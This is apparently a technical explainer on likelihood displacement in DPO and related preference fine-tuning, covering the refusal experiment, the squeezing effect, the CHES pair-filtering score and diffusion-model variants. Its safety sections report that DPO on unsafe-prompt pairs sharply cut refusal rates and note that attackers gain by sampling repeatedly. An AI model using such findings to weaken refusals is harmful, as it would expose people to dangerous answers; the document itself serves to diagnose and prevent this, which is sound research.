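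Because the models refused so often, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In such a pair, training lowers the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much as it did with "Never" and "No". Complying with the request corresponds to "Yes" in that example.

After one pass through the data, both models refused much less often on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
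|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

After DPO training, Llama answered two thirds of the unsafe prompts, up from about a quarter. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. During training, the DPO loss went down, as it should in a successful run, but the chosen refusals also became less likely. Razin and colleagues give examples of prompts for which the model originally produced two refusals but complied after training.

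The trade of refusals for helpfulness often seen in safety training cannot explain the drop in refusals here, because the data contained only unsafe prompts and every pair with one refusal favoured the refusal. The reward model's choices between two refusals also mattered little, since picking the chosen output at random in tied pairs gave similar results. The refusal rate dropped both when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals and when they trained only on pairs with two compliant answers. The word analogy does not fully explain these results, because training on two compliant answers might be expected to push probability towards refusing. The similarity of the outputs within a pair seems to matter more than whether they are refusals, and training only on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop.

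The size of the drop may partly depend on the training settings. With about 370 training prompts and batches of 32, one pass takes only about a dozen updates. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one that left the loss lower at the end of training than at the start. A developer who used a smaller rate might see a smaller drop, but the researchers' rule for choosing the rate is reasonable, and a developer who followed it would not have been alerted to the problem. They don't claim that the effect is universal, and they note that developers have aligned many models successfully with the same family of methods.

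### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a different explanation, which starts from the effect of lowering the rejected output's probability alone. They argue that when that output is already unlikely, making it less likely also takes probability from almost every other output and concentrates it on whichever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

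This follows from the softmax. Suppose the internal representation is fixed and has length one. When a step of size one pushes a token down, that token's score falls by one minus its probability, and every other token's score rises by its own probability. The scores of likely tokens therefore rise a lot, while those of unlikely tokens barely change. The table shows two such steps from the same starting point.

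| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, the least likely token, takes less than 0.01 from D, but B and C also lose probability and A gains 0.10. If B were a good answer, it would have become less likely even though the step didn't target it. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over all the other tokens. Off-policy pairs resemble the first case, because the rejected output may be very unlikely under the model being trained.

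Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, training each on 5,000 pairs from one of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked outputs not in the training data, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected outputs, answers to other questions and random English sentences. Under DPO, every kind of output they tracked became less likely. Paraphrases of the chosen output lost probability faster than the chosen output itself, whose probability DPO directly acts to raise.

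To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen outputs. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probability of chosen outputs rose less during SFT, from −130 to −90. Each top-ranked token follows the words of the chosen output, so together these tokens do not form a text that the model would write. But the rise does mean that the model had become much more certain of its first choice at each position. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

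They also tested whether squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely outputs. If it does, it should weaken when the rejected outputs are more likely at the start, so they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected outputs before DPO. Other outputs then lost probability more slowly, and the top-ranked tokens gained it more slowly. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time.

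*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same account to models that take images as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", which are rejected outputs that the model can already tell apart from good ones. Their gradients can remain disproportionately large even when the loss is small.

### Comparing the two explanations

Both groups trace the fall in chosen outputs to the downward push on the rejected output, and conclude that the probability can end up on outputs that no rater saw. Ren and Sutherland write that the findings of Razin and colleagues align well with theirs. Razin and colleagues are less sure, pointing out that the squeezing calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen output, which cancels the squeezing in the same simple setting.

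Suppose that B is the chosen token in the table above and D the rejected one. The push on B raises its score by one minus its probability and lowers each other token's score by that token's own probability. Together, the pushes on B and D raise B's score by exactly one, lower D's by one, and leave those of A and C unchanged. B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.41, and A's falls to 0.52. So with a fixed representation and one-token outputs, squeezing cannot make the chosen output less likely.

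The objection is correct for that setting, but it doesn't rule out squeezing in longer texts. The two pushes cancel only when they act at the same position after the same words. Once two outputs diverge, each push acts in a different context, and the model may respond to one more strongly than to the other. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated after that point, and their measurements come from real outputs of many tokens.

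The refusal experiment is hard to explain by squeezing alone. The models had generated the rejected answers themselves, so these were not especially unlikely, and refusing was already the most common behaviour. If probability had moved to the most common behaviour, refusal rates should have risen. The test is not decisive, because squeezing acts on tokens rather than kinds of behaviour, and a typical refusal can still contain improbable words. Similarity between the two outputs does not by itself explain why the model's top-ranked tokens gained so much in the Pythia and Qwen experiments. The two effects may well operate together. In Razin and colleagues' formula, alignment with $W_w - W_l$ determines the change in a token's log-probability, but for the same change, a token that is already likely gains more probability.

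The two accounts give people preparing data reasons to avoid different pairs. Squeezing is worst when the model assigns the rejected output a very low probability, which is a reason to use the model's own outputs. But a model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals, and Razin and colleagues found such similar pairs harmful.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the experiments above date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. Researchers still treat displacement as an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and links it to preference pairs in which the model represents the two outputs similarly.

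However, recent experiments mostly use the same generation of models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks the log-probabilities of chosen summaries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares remedies on Llama-3-8B. A limited search found no repeat of the refusal experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether current models would lose as many refusals under the same training.

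## Judging which applications are at risk

A model draws each output at random according to its probabilities, so users are affected by the total probability of a class of outputs, such as all the answers that comply with a dangerous request or all the solutions that reach the right number. The margin between two particular texts has no direct effect on the draw. Different applications depend on different classes, so a shift in probability that ruins one product can be harmless in another.

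### From probabilities to unwanted outputs

Suppose a product generates 10 million outputs a day and one in a million is unwanted, so users receive about 10 unwanted outputs a day. If preference fine-tuning raises the rate to one in 100,000, they receive about 100. This tenfold rise is an increase of only 2.3 in log-probability, whereas the rejected output in outcome A gained 7. If every unwanted output gained 7, users would receive about 11,000 a day.

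The margin between the chosen and unwanted behaviours can widen even as the unwanted one becomes more likely. For example, if training raises the behaviour that raters chose from 5% of outputs to 80%, and the unwanted behaviour from one in a million to one in 100,000, the chosen behaviour goes from 50,000 times as common as the unwanted one to 80,000 times. The logarithm of that ratio grows from 10.8 to 11.3. Both behaviours become more common because all other outputs fall from 95% of the total to 20%.

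The risk that fine-tuning makes both the chosen and the unwanted behaviour much more likely arises mainly while the chosen behaviour is still rare. If the chosen behaviour starts at 90%, its probability can grow by a factor of 1.11 at most, so a tenfold rise in the unwanted behaviour would lower the ratio of chosen to unwanted, which training is meant to raise. In a model that already behaves as raters want, the greater worry is that the chosen behaviour becomes less likely. This is only a rough guide, because the loss compares particular texts and not behaviours.

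Small rates also matter more when someone samples repeatedly, as an attacker does by sending the same request many times. If each output is unwanted with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, this chance rises from about 10% to 26% over 100 samples, and from 63% to 95% over 1,000.

### Refusing unsafe requests

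Any increase in compliance matters for a model that has to refuse unsafe requests, because one complete answer may be all the person asking needs. If the rejected output is a dangerous answer, fine-tuning that makes both the preferred and rejected outputs more likely does harm directly.

A fall in the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can do just as much harm if refusals as a group become less likely, as they did in the refusal experiment. But a single chosen refusal can lose 10 units of log-probability without harm if other refusals gain the probability it loses. The developer needs to know the compliance rate, which can't be determined from the log-probabilities of the training pairs.

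### Mathematics, code and imitation of a stronger model

In other applications, the main danger is that the chosen output becomes less likely. Yuan and colleagues name two such applications. One is training a small model to imitate a stronger one, where the stronger model commonly writes the chosen outputs. The other is mathematics and code, where the chosen outputs can be human demonstrations. In both cases the developer wants the model to produce the chosen output, so its probability should rise, or at least not fall.

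In mathematics, lowering the probability of a correct solution is rarely harmless, because most of the alternatives are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. If the log-probability of producing any correct solution falls by 0.3, the success rate drops to 44%. A change of that size would be hard to notice on a plot of log-probabilities, where the values for individual outputs often change by tens of units.

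These tasks also tend to produce the kind of pair that causes the fall. In 2024, Pal and colleagues reported the fall when only a few edits separated the two outputs in each pair. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may differ from the right one by a single digit, and a faulty program may differ from a working one by a single index. The two outputs then share most of their text, which aligns their gradients. Pal and colleagues responded with DPOP, a loss that adds a penalty when the chosen output's probability drops below its reference value.

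A correct solution can become less likely without the model becoming less accurate. Every finished solution is either right or wrong, so right and wrong solutions cannot both lose probability overall. If the chosen and rejected solutions in a pair both become less likely, other solutions have gained probability, and these may include correct ones in different words. A human-written solution, for example, could lose probability because the model now favours its own phrasing. Falling log-probabilities are therefore a reason to test accuracy, but they are not evidence that it has dropped. For code, the case rests more on this reasoning than on measurement, since Yuan and colleagues ran their own experiments on summaries and sentiment labels.

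Imitation is at greater risk because the developer wants the model to adopt the stronger model's way of answering as well as its conclusions. If training succeeds, the model should also assign more probability to good answers it has never seen. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO and reported that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected outputs also fell on a test set. Some outputs became more likely, but the average decline shows that the effect extends beyond the training pairs.

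### Answering questions about images

A similar problem arises in models that take an image and a question as input, since only a few answers agree with the image. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained InternVL3, an open model of this type, on about 320,000 preference pairs. Part of the data trained the model to imitate GPT-4o, which wrote the chosen image descriptions. The model itself wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without seeing the image. For multiple-choice questions and text recognition, the researchers sampled at least 32 answers per prompt and used rules to sort them into right and wrong.

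POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture. After DPO, the 14-billion-parameter version's score fell from 88.48 to 86.89, and the 8-billion-parameter version's fell from 88.80 to 86.85. Huang and colleagues also trained with their own loss, ACPO, which weakens the push against the rejected output once the margin reaches a target. With ACPO, the larger model scored 89.22 and the smaller one 89.32.

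They attribute the drop under DPO to likelihood displacement. In their account, the correct words for what is in the image appear in both outputs of a pair, so making the rejected output less likely also makes those words less likely in the chosen one. The model then relies more on which words usually go together and less on the picture. In a case study, the ACPO model's attention to the image was on average 4.66% higher than the DPO model's.

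Their probability measurements do not fit this account well. They report rewards, which are changes in log-probability from the reference model multiplied by $\beta$, here 0.1. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. A reward of +2 means that chosen outputs ended about 20 units of log-probability above where they started, so there was no displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. IPO, another loss in the comparison, hardly changed the rewards, yet the larger model scored 88.71 on POPE after IPO training, slightly better than before. A higher final probability for chosen outputs therefore did not always go with better answers. The chosen reward's decline from its peak or the strong push against rejected outputs may still have done damage, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The dataset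 is also private, so other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly.

For models that watch video, *LeanPO* (2025) argues that repetition between frames makes displacement worse, and calls for investigation of the problem.

### Open-ended conversation

Displacement is less of a worry for requests with many good answers, such as travel advice or a birthday poem. With on-policy pairs, the chosen output is also only the better of the model's own two attempts, so if both were mediocre, making both less likely could be an improvement.

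The DPO run that lowered InternVL3's POPE score offers some support. The same training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, from 0.480 to 0.500, and its score on a test of reading text in images from 0.456 to 0.479. These gains came despite the decline in chosen rewards late in training. Huang and colleagues got a higher instruction-following score, 0.570, with their own loss, so ordinary DPO may have achieved only part of the possible gain.

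Results from another method also suggest that displacement makes models somewhat worse at conversation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes ComPO, which handles pairs whose two outputs have similar likelihoods separately. For these pairs, it tries small random changes to the model and favours those that make the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of following the gradient of a preference loss. The paper reports better length-adjusted win rates than existing methods on several model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Its checks on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement. But ComPO changes how the model learns from these pairs in several ways at once, so the improvement may have other causes.

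Displacement in conversation is often harmless, though the evidence for this is indirect. Whether it is harmless depends on the type of request. The same users ask a general assistant for poems, sums and dangerous instructions, so its developer has to check each type separately rather than judge the product as a whole.

### Image generators and Diffusion-DPO

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. To train one, developers take a finished image $x$, add random noise $\epsilon$ to produce a noisy version $x_t$, and have the network predict the noise they added. The denoising error is the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction:

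$$E_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the step, which sets the amount of noise, $c$ is the user's prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

DPO needs the log-probability of each output, and a diffusion model does not provide one. It can reach the same image through countless different sequences of noisy images, and the probability of the image is the total over all of them. Diffusion-DPO, a 2023 adaptation of DPO, therefore works with an approximation. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation:

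1. Diffusion-DPO scores a whole sequence of denoising steps instead of the final image alone.
2. Jensen's inequality allows it to move an average from inside the loss to outside, which gives an upper bound on the original loss. Training can then use one randomly chosen step at a time.
3. Generating full sequences during training would be slow, so the method makes noisy images by adding noise to the two finished images in the pair.

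Each denoising step follows a Gaussian distribution, and the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from its mean. The change in log-probability from the reference model, $\Delta(x)$, therefore becomes a change in denoising error with the sign reversed. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta'\,[\,(E_\theta(x_w) - E_{\text{ref}}(x_w)) - (E_\theta(x_l) - E_{\text{ref}}(x_l))\,]\big)\Big]$$

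where $\beta'$ is $\beta$ with the constants absorbed, and the average runs over pairs, steps and noise. A lower error corresponds to a higher probability.

Like the original, this loss can fall even when the model gets worse at modelling both examples in a pair. Suppose the reference model has a denoising error of 0.20 on both images. Training could change the errors to 0.18 on the chosen image and 0.22 on the rejected one, as intended, or to 0.24 and 0.28. The gap is 0.04 in both cases, so the loss is the same, but in the second case the model has become worse at denoising both images.

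Fu, Wang and colleagues measured this second pattern in *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025). They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image generator, on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image pairs ranked by people. As the margin widened, the error rose on both chosen and rejected images. With longer training, two automatic measures of human preference rose at first, then levelled off or declined. The images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

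Images are probably vulnerable for a similar reason to mathematics. Most arrangements of pixels are not pictures of anything, so probability that leaves good images can easily end up on bad ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, illustrate this with a toy model that had learned to generate points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space. They paired points from the left and right halves of the circle and always labelled the right-hand point as preferred. DPO moved probability to the right half, as intended, but the model also began to produce many points off the circle. They argue that real image generators drift away from natural images in the same way, because the denoising error counts deviations in all directions equally, whether or not they lead to another plausible picture.

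A model trained with Diffusion-DPO can become less accurate on the training images and still produce pictures that score better, at least for a while. In Fu and colleagues' comparison with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, automatic scoring models gave the Diffusion-DPO version's image the higher score for about 67% of prompts, averaged over five scoring models. Kang and colleagues found averages between 65% and 70% on three sets of prompts. Both groups relied on automatic scores, which may miss faults that a person would notice.

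Other results suggest that training against rejected images can make outputs worse. In both studies, plain SFT scored better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But on the newer SDXL, SFT lowered all five of Fu and colleagues' scores, so dropping the rejected images doesn't always help. Fu and colleagues also weakened the push away from the rejected image whenever it would raise the error on the chosen one, and the average win rate against the original model rose from 67% to 77%.

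After that change, the error decreased on both chosen and rejected images, which corresponds to both outputs becoming more likely in a text model. The generated pictures also improved. The rejected images in such a dataset are mostly ordinary pictures that somebody liked a little less, so making them more likely does little harm. But if a developer used rejected images to stop a generator from producing violent or sexual content, making those images more likely would be a failure.

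### Video generators

Video generators have the same difficulty with probabilities. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the likelihood of a finished video is impractical to compute directly, so developers usually use denoising errors for preference training instead. It also describes DPO as particularly attractive for video because good reward models are hard to train.

Two videos that one model generates from the same prompt often look alike. In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators label 9,788 pairs, and only 10.9% of the data had both a clear contrast and a good chosen video. Similar pairs are the most likely to cause problems, and *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) derives for video the same gradient condition that Yuan and colleagues found for text.

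Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, observed the fall in the chosen video's probability while training with VideoDPO, an existing method. They found that when the margin is small, a training step changes the probabilities of the two videos by nearly the same amount. DPO applies its strongest updates to these pairs, so lowering the rejected video's probability also lowers the chosen one's. They also describe a problem at large margins, where the gradient shrinks towards zero and the chosen video's probability stops rising. They count this as displacement too, but it is better to treat it as a separate and milder problem because the probability does not fall.

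When Du and colleagues trained large video models with DPO, training often collapsed and the models produced videos with grid-like blurring. They attribute the collapse to how fast the loss falls. There are many more ways to predict noise badly than to predict it well, so a model under no other constraint tends to widen the gap between its errors on preferred and rejected videos by letting both errors grow. The loss then drops abruptly, and a developer who watched only the loss could mistake the collapse for quick success.

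### Movements and symptoms by application

For image and video generators, the table gives movements in terms of denoising error, which rises when probability falls.

| Application | Harmful movement | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | Dangerous answers become more likely, or refusals as a group become less likely | The model complies more often, especially over repeated attempts |
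| Mathematics and code | Correct solutions as a group become less likely | Fewer right answers and fewer programs that pass their tests |
| Imitating a stronger model | The stronger model's outputs become less likely | Answers stay unlike those of the stronger model, including on new prompts |
| Answering questions about images | Answers that match the image become less likely | The model describes objects that are not there |
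| Open-ended conversation | Often none; a joint fall does harm if poor answers gain | Repeated phrases, or lower ratings in comparisons |
| Generating images | Error rises on both chosen and rejected images | Excessive saturation, texture artefacts, and preference scores that level off or decline |
| Keeping unsafe content out of generated images | Error falls on the rejected images | More unsafe images |
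| Generating video | Error rises on both chosen and rejected videos | Grid-like blurring |

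## Choosing preference pairs

The choice of training pairs can determine whether preference fine-tuning helps or harms. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with a small selection of the same data, the models refused more unsafe requests after training instead of fewer. They selected the pairs using their CHES score, which uses a model's internal representations to estimate how much training on a pair will lower the probability of its chosen output.

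### The CHES score

The score uses the hidden vectors $h$, the model's internal representations at each position. Let $H_w$ be their sum over the chosen output, and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Suppose the vectors have two entries and $H_w$ is (2, 1), which has a squared norm of 5. A rejected output with $H_l$ = (3, 1) gives an inner product of 7 and a score of 7 − 5 = +2. A rejected output with $H_l$ = (0, 1) gives an inner product of 1 and a score of 1 − 5 = −4. The higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen output's probability.

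The formula has the same form as the gradient condition for the chosen output, with sums of hidden vectors in place of the gradients. The full theory also multiplies each product of two hidden vectors by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one because most are positive (over 69% on average, across three models and two datasets). The score is therefore better for ranking pairs than for predicting exactly which chosen outputs will lose probability.

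Because of this simplification, the score takes little computation. Checking the gradient condition would take a backward pass for every output, each producing as many numbers as the model has parameters. Getting the hidden vectors takes only a forward pass, in which the model reads each output once without generating any text. DPO needs the reference model's log-probabilities for the same outputs anyway, and one pass can supply both. But the score depends on how a particular model represents the pair, so a developer who changes the model has to compute it again.

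The rejected output can become more likely even when the CHES score is low. By the same reasoning, that risk depends on $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_l\|^2$, which subtracts the rejected output's squared norm instead of the chosen output's. If $H_w$ is (2, 1) and $H_l$ is (1, 0), the CHES score is low, at −3, but this mirrored score is +1. The mirrored score requires no extra computation, but it is an extrapolation from the theory, and the experiments on the CHES score tracked only chosen outputs.

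### Correcting for length

The score uses sums of hidden vectors, so long outputs have a large effect on it. In current models, these vectors mostly point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between them are positive. A longer rejected output therefore tends to raise the score, whatever it contains.

In the extreme case where every token has the same vector, (1, 0), a pair with a 10-token chosen output and a 20-token rejected one scores 200 − 100 = +100. Swapping the two outputs gives 200 − 400 = −200. In real data, too, pairs tend to score higher when the chosen output is the shorter one. One of Llama's lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token chosen recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token rejected answer that contains only a title and a confidence rating. One of its highest-scoring pairs has a 210-token chosen answer to a mathematics question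 and a 425-token rejected one.

A developer who kept only the lowest raw scores would thus collect pairs in which the longer answer wins, and DPO could learn to write longer answers. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues replace the sums with averages before they filter:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}(y_w, y_l) = \langle \bar H_w, \bar H_l\rangle - \|\bar H_w\|^2, \qquad \bar H = \frac{H}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

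In the extreme case, both versions of the pair now score zero.

### Tests on ordinary preference data

To test whether the raw score predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by score. They took 512 pairs from the bottom of the ranking, 512 from the top, and 512 from around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with one pass of DPO (16 updates) and measured the average change in the chosen outputs' log-probability.

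On UltraFeedback, the subsets' results followed exactly the same order as their scores for every model. Training on subsets with high scores made the chosen outputs much less likely, while training on those with the lowest scores made them more likely. The findings were similar on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss.

They ran the same test with two other measures of similarity. The first, edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Pal and colleagues had suggested that a low edit distance causes displacement. The second is the inner product of the two hidden vectors at the end of the outputs. Neither measure predicted displacement. The chosen outputs became more likely at almost every percentile, and the few decreases were minor.

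The failure of edit distance on UltraFeedback does not contradict the case Pal and colleagues described, in which the outputs differ by a few edits. UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so even its closest pairs probably differ in much of their wording. A dataset of nearly identical mathematics solutions might give a different result.

The perfect ranking is also weaker evidence for CHES than it appears, because these tests used the version without the length correction. Subsets with high scores tended to have longer rejected outputs, and subsets with low scores had longer chosen ones. Length alone might have predicted much of the difference, but the tests did not compare CHES with length. The evidence for the corrected score comes from the refusal experiment.

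### Retraining on the least similar pairs

In that experiment, ordinary DPO cut the refusal rates of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct sharply. Razin and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores.
- They kept all the pairs but added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the chosen output directly.
- They replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench. A diverse set of models had written these answers and people had labelled them. The chosen output was always a refusal and the rejected output always an answer that complied.

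All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The comparison was fair to the SFT term because the researchers had tried three weights for it and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

The log-probabilities of the chosen outputs give a different ranking of the remedies:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT, change in chosen log-probability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, change in chosen log-probability | Refusal rate |
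|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering did not stop displacement. In Gemma, the chosen refusals lost almost as much log-probability with filtering as without it, yet the model refused more often. Other refusals must have become more likely, which makes this displacement benign. A developer judging the three remedies by the chosen outputs' log-probabilities would have ranked filtering last. IPO produced the same pattern.

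The filtered dataset has only about 18 pairs, too few to fill a single batch, which complicates the result. Less training usually changes a model less, so the smaller amount of data could be part of the reason refusal rates didn't drop. The amount of data can't explain why refusals increased, but a control run on a random 5% of the pairs would have shown how much the selection contributed. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, and refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

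It is also uncertain how much the score adds to a simpler rule. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score high, and mixed pairs, with one of each, tended to score low. So the filter largely selected pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a dangerous answer, and a developer could find those from the labels alone. The gold pairs follow exactly this rule, and training on them also avoided the drop, though with a learning rate one fifth as high. Razin and colleagues report no training run on all the mixed pairs, which would have tested the simpler rule directly.

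The CHES score may be more useful for tasks without such clear types, but there is less evidence. The researchers leave open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following.

### The case for keeping similar pairs

A filter that keeps 5% to 15% of the data discards most of the comparisons that raters were paid to make. It may also discard the pairs that show the finest distinctions, such as a correct proof and the same proof with a wrong step. Two recent methods try to use pairs of similar responses without applying an ordinary preference loss to them. They define similarity differently from CHES and from each other, so their results don't directly test the CHES filter.

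In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult when a rater gave its two outputs nearly the same score. In about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, the scores differ by less than one point. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the model's win rates fell as the rating gap narrowed.

Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest. It runs DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then SFT on the chosen outputs of the remaining 7,387. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 14.4% after MixDPO and 9.4% after DPO. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 7.7% and 5.1%.

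On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, Llama scored lower after MixDPO on both reported win rates (16.6% against 20.4%, and 26.3% against 31.2%), although the paper describes the gains as consistent. The benefit also depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 moved about half the dataset to SFT, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. SFT on a small share of hard pairs may be a useful finishing step, but these results don't support using it on most pairs.

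A narrow rating gap is also a poor guide to displacement. Two good travel itineraries for different cities can receive equal scores but share almost no sentences. A correct and an incorrect solution can differ by one digit but receive very different scores, so MixDPO would send that pair to DPO. The main experiments report win rates and judges' scores, but not refusals or the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected outputs. Those measurements matter because earlier experiments found that SFT on a chosen output can also make similar rejected outputs more likely. If the rejected output is dangerous, moving the pair to SFT removes the only training signal against it.

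ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keeps that push. It classes a pair as "noisy" if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two outputs are within 3 units of each other. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, it works through noisy pairs as follows:

1. It makes 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's output layer, one at a time.
2. It checks whether each change makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected output less likely. A change that raises both fails the check, and so does one that lowers both.
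3. It combines the changes into one direction, counting those that passed in favour and those that failed against.
4. It discards the smallest entries, which leaves about 1% of the output layer to update. If too few changes passed, it skips the update.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | DPO without noisy pairs, then ComPO |
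|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Discarding the noisy pairs made little difference to the win rate. According to the paper, this suggests that the log-probability margin is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. Two outputs can have similar log-probabilities, such as −50 and −52, and be about entirely different things. The paper proposes that CHES might separate the pairs better.

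ComPO then improved the win rate of all four models using only 100 noisy pairs. The gains may be smaller than the table shows. In the paper's five repeat runs with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best result matched the table's 26.2%, but the average was 25.0%, less than one point above DPO. The model's Arena-Hard score also fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. A later version of the method also samples unlabelled text from the current model and takes smaller steps when the model has drifted from the reference. With this version and a scheme that reuses successful batches, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 18.6%, compared with 15.3% after DPO.

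The paper reports log-probabilities only for individual pairs. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the chosen output rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected output fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both moved in the intended direction, but the changes are tiny and the method selects for them. ComPO also leaves the hidden vectors fixed, which in the one-token theory is enough to keep the chosen output from becoming less likely, so the comparison step may not be the only cause. The main experiments include no count of refusals or other unwanted outputs, and whether ComPO would have prevented the loss of refusals remains untested.

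### Pairs from the model's own outputs

On the squeezing account, on-policy pairs are preferable, but they can still cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, the pairs that caused harm were on-policy, while the gold pairs, which other models had written, caused no displacement. The problem grows as a model improves, because more pairs then consist of two good outputs.

Sampling more than two outputs per prompt makes it more likely that they include both a refusal and a compliant answer. If a model refuses each request with probability 0.744, as Llama did on average before training, two independent samples include both only 38% of the time, while eight include both about 91% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model refuses some prompts every time and others hardly ever. When all the samples for a prompt are refusals, there may be little left to teach, and leaving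 the prompt out is better than forcing a choice between two refusals. Razin and colleagues suggest using CHES to pick distinct pairs from a larger pool, perhaps with candidates from several models, but they have not tested this.

The quality of the samples matters as well as their variety. If the chosen output is only the better of two poor answers, training may make other poor answers more likely too, because its effect spills over to similar responses, as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes. Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting a good answer, but only if the model sometimes produces one. If it never does, a developer may have to add human-written answers, as in the mathematics experiment. This brings back the off-policy problem in a milder form, because only the chosen output is off-policy.

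### A procedure for a new dataset

A developer can check a dataset before committing to a full training run. The order below puts the cheapest checks first.

1. **Sort the outputs by type.** For safety data the types are refusals and compliant answers, and for mathematics they are right and wrong solutions. Count the pairs in which both outputs have the same type and read a sample of them. In the refusal experiment, this count would have revealed how many pairs contained two refusals.
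2. **Score the pairs.** Compute the length-normalised CHES score with the model that is about to be trained. If the pairs of the same type cluster at the top, the labels and the score agree on what to remove. If pairs of different types also score high, look at their wording.
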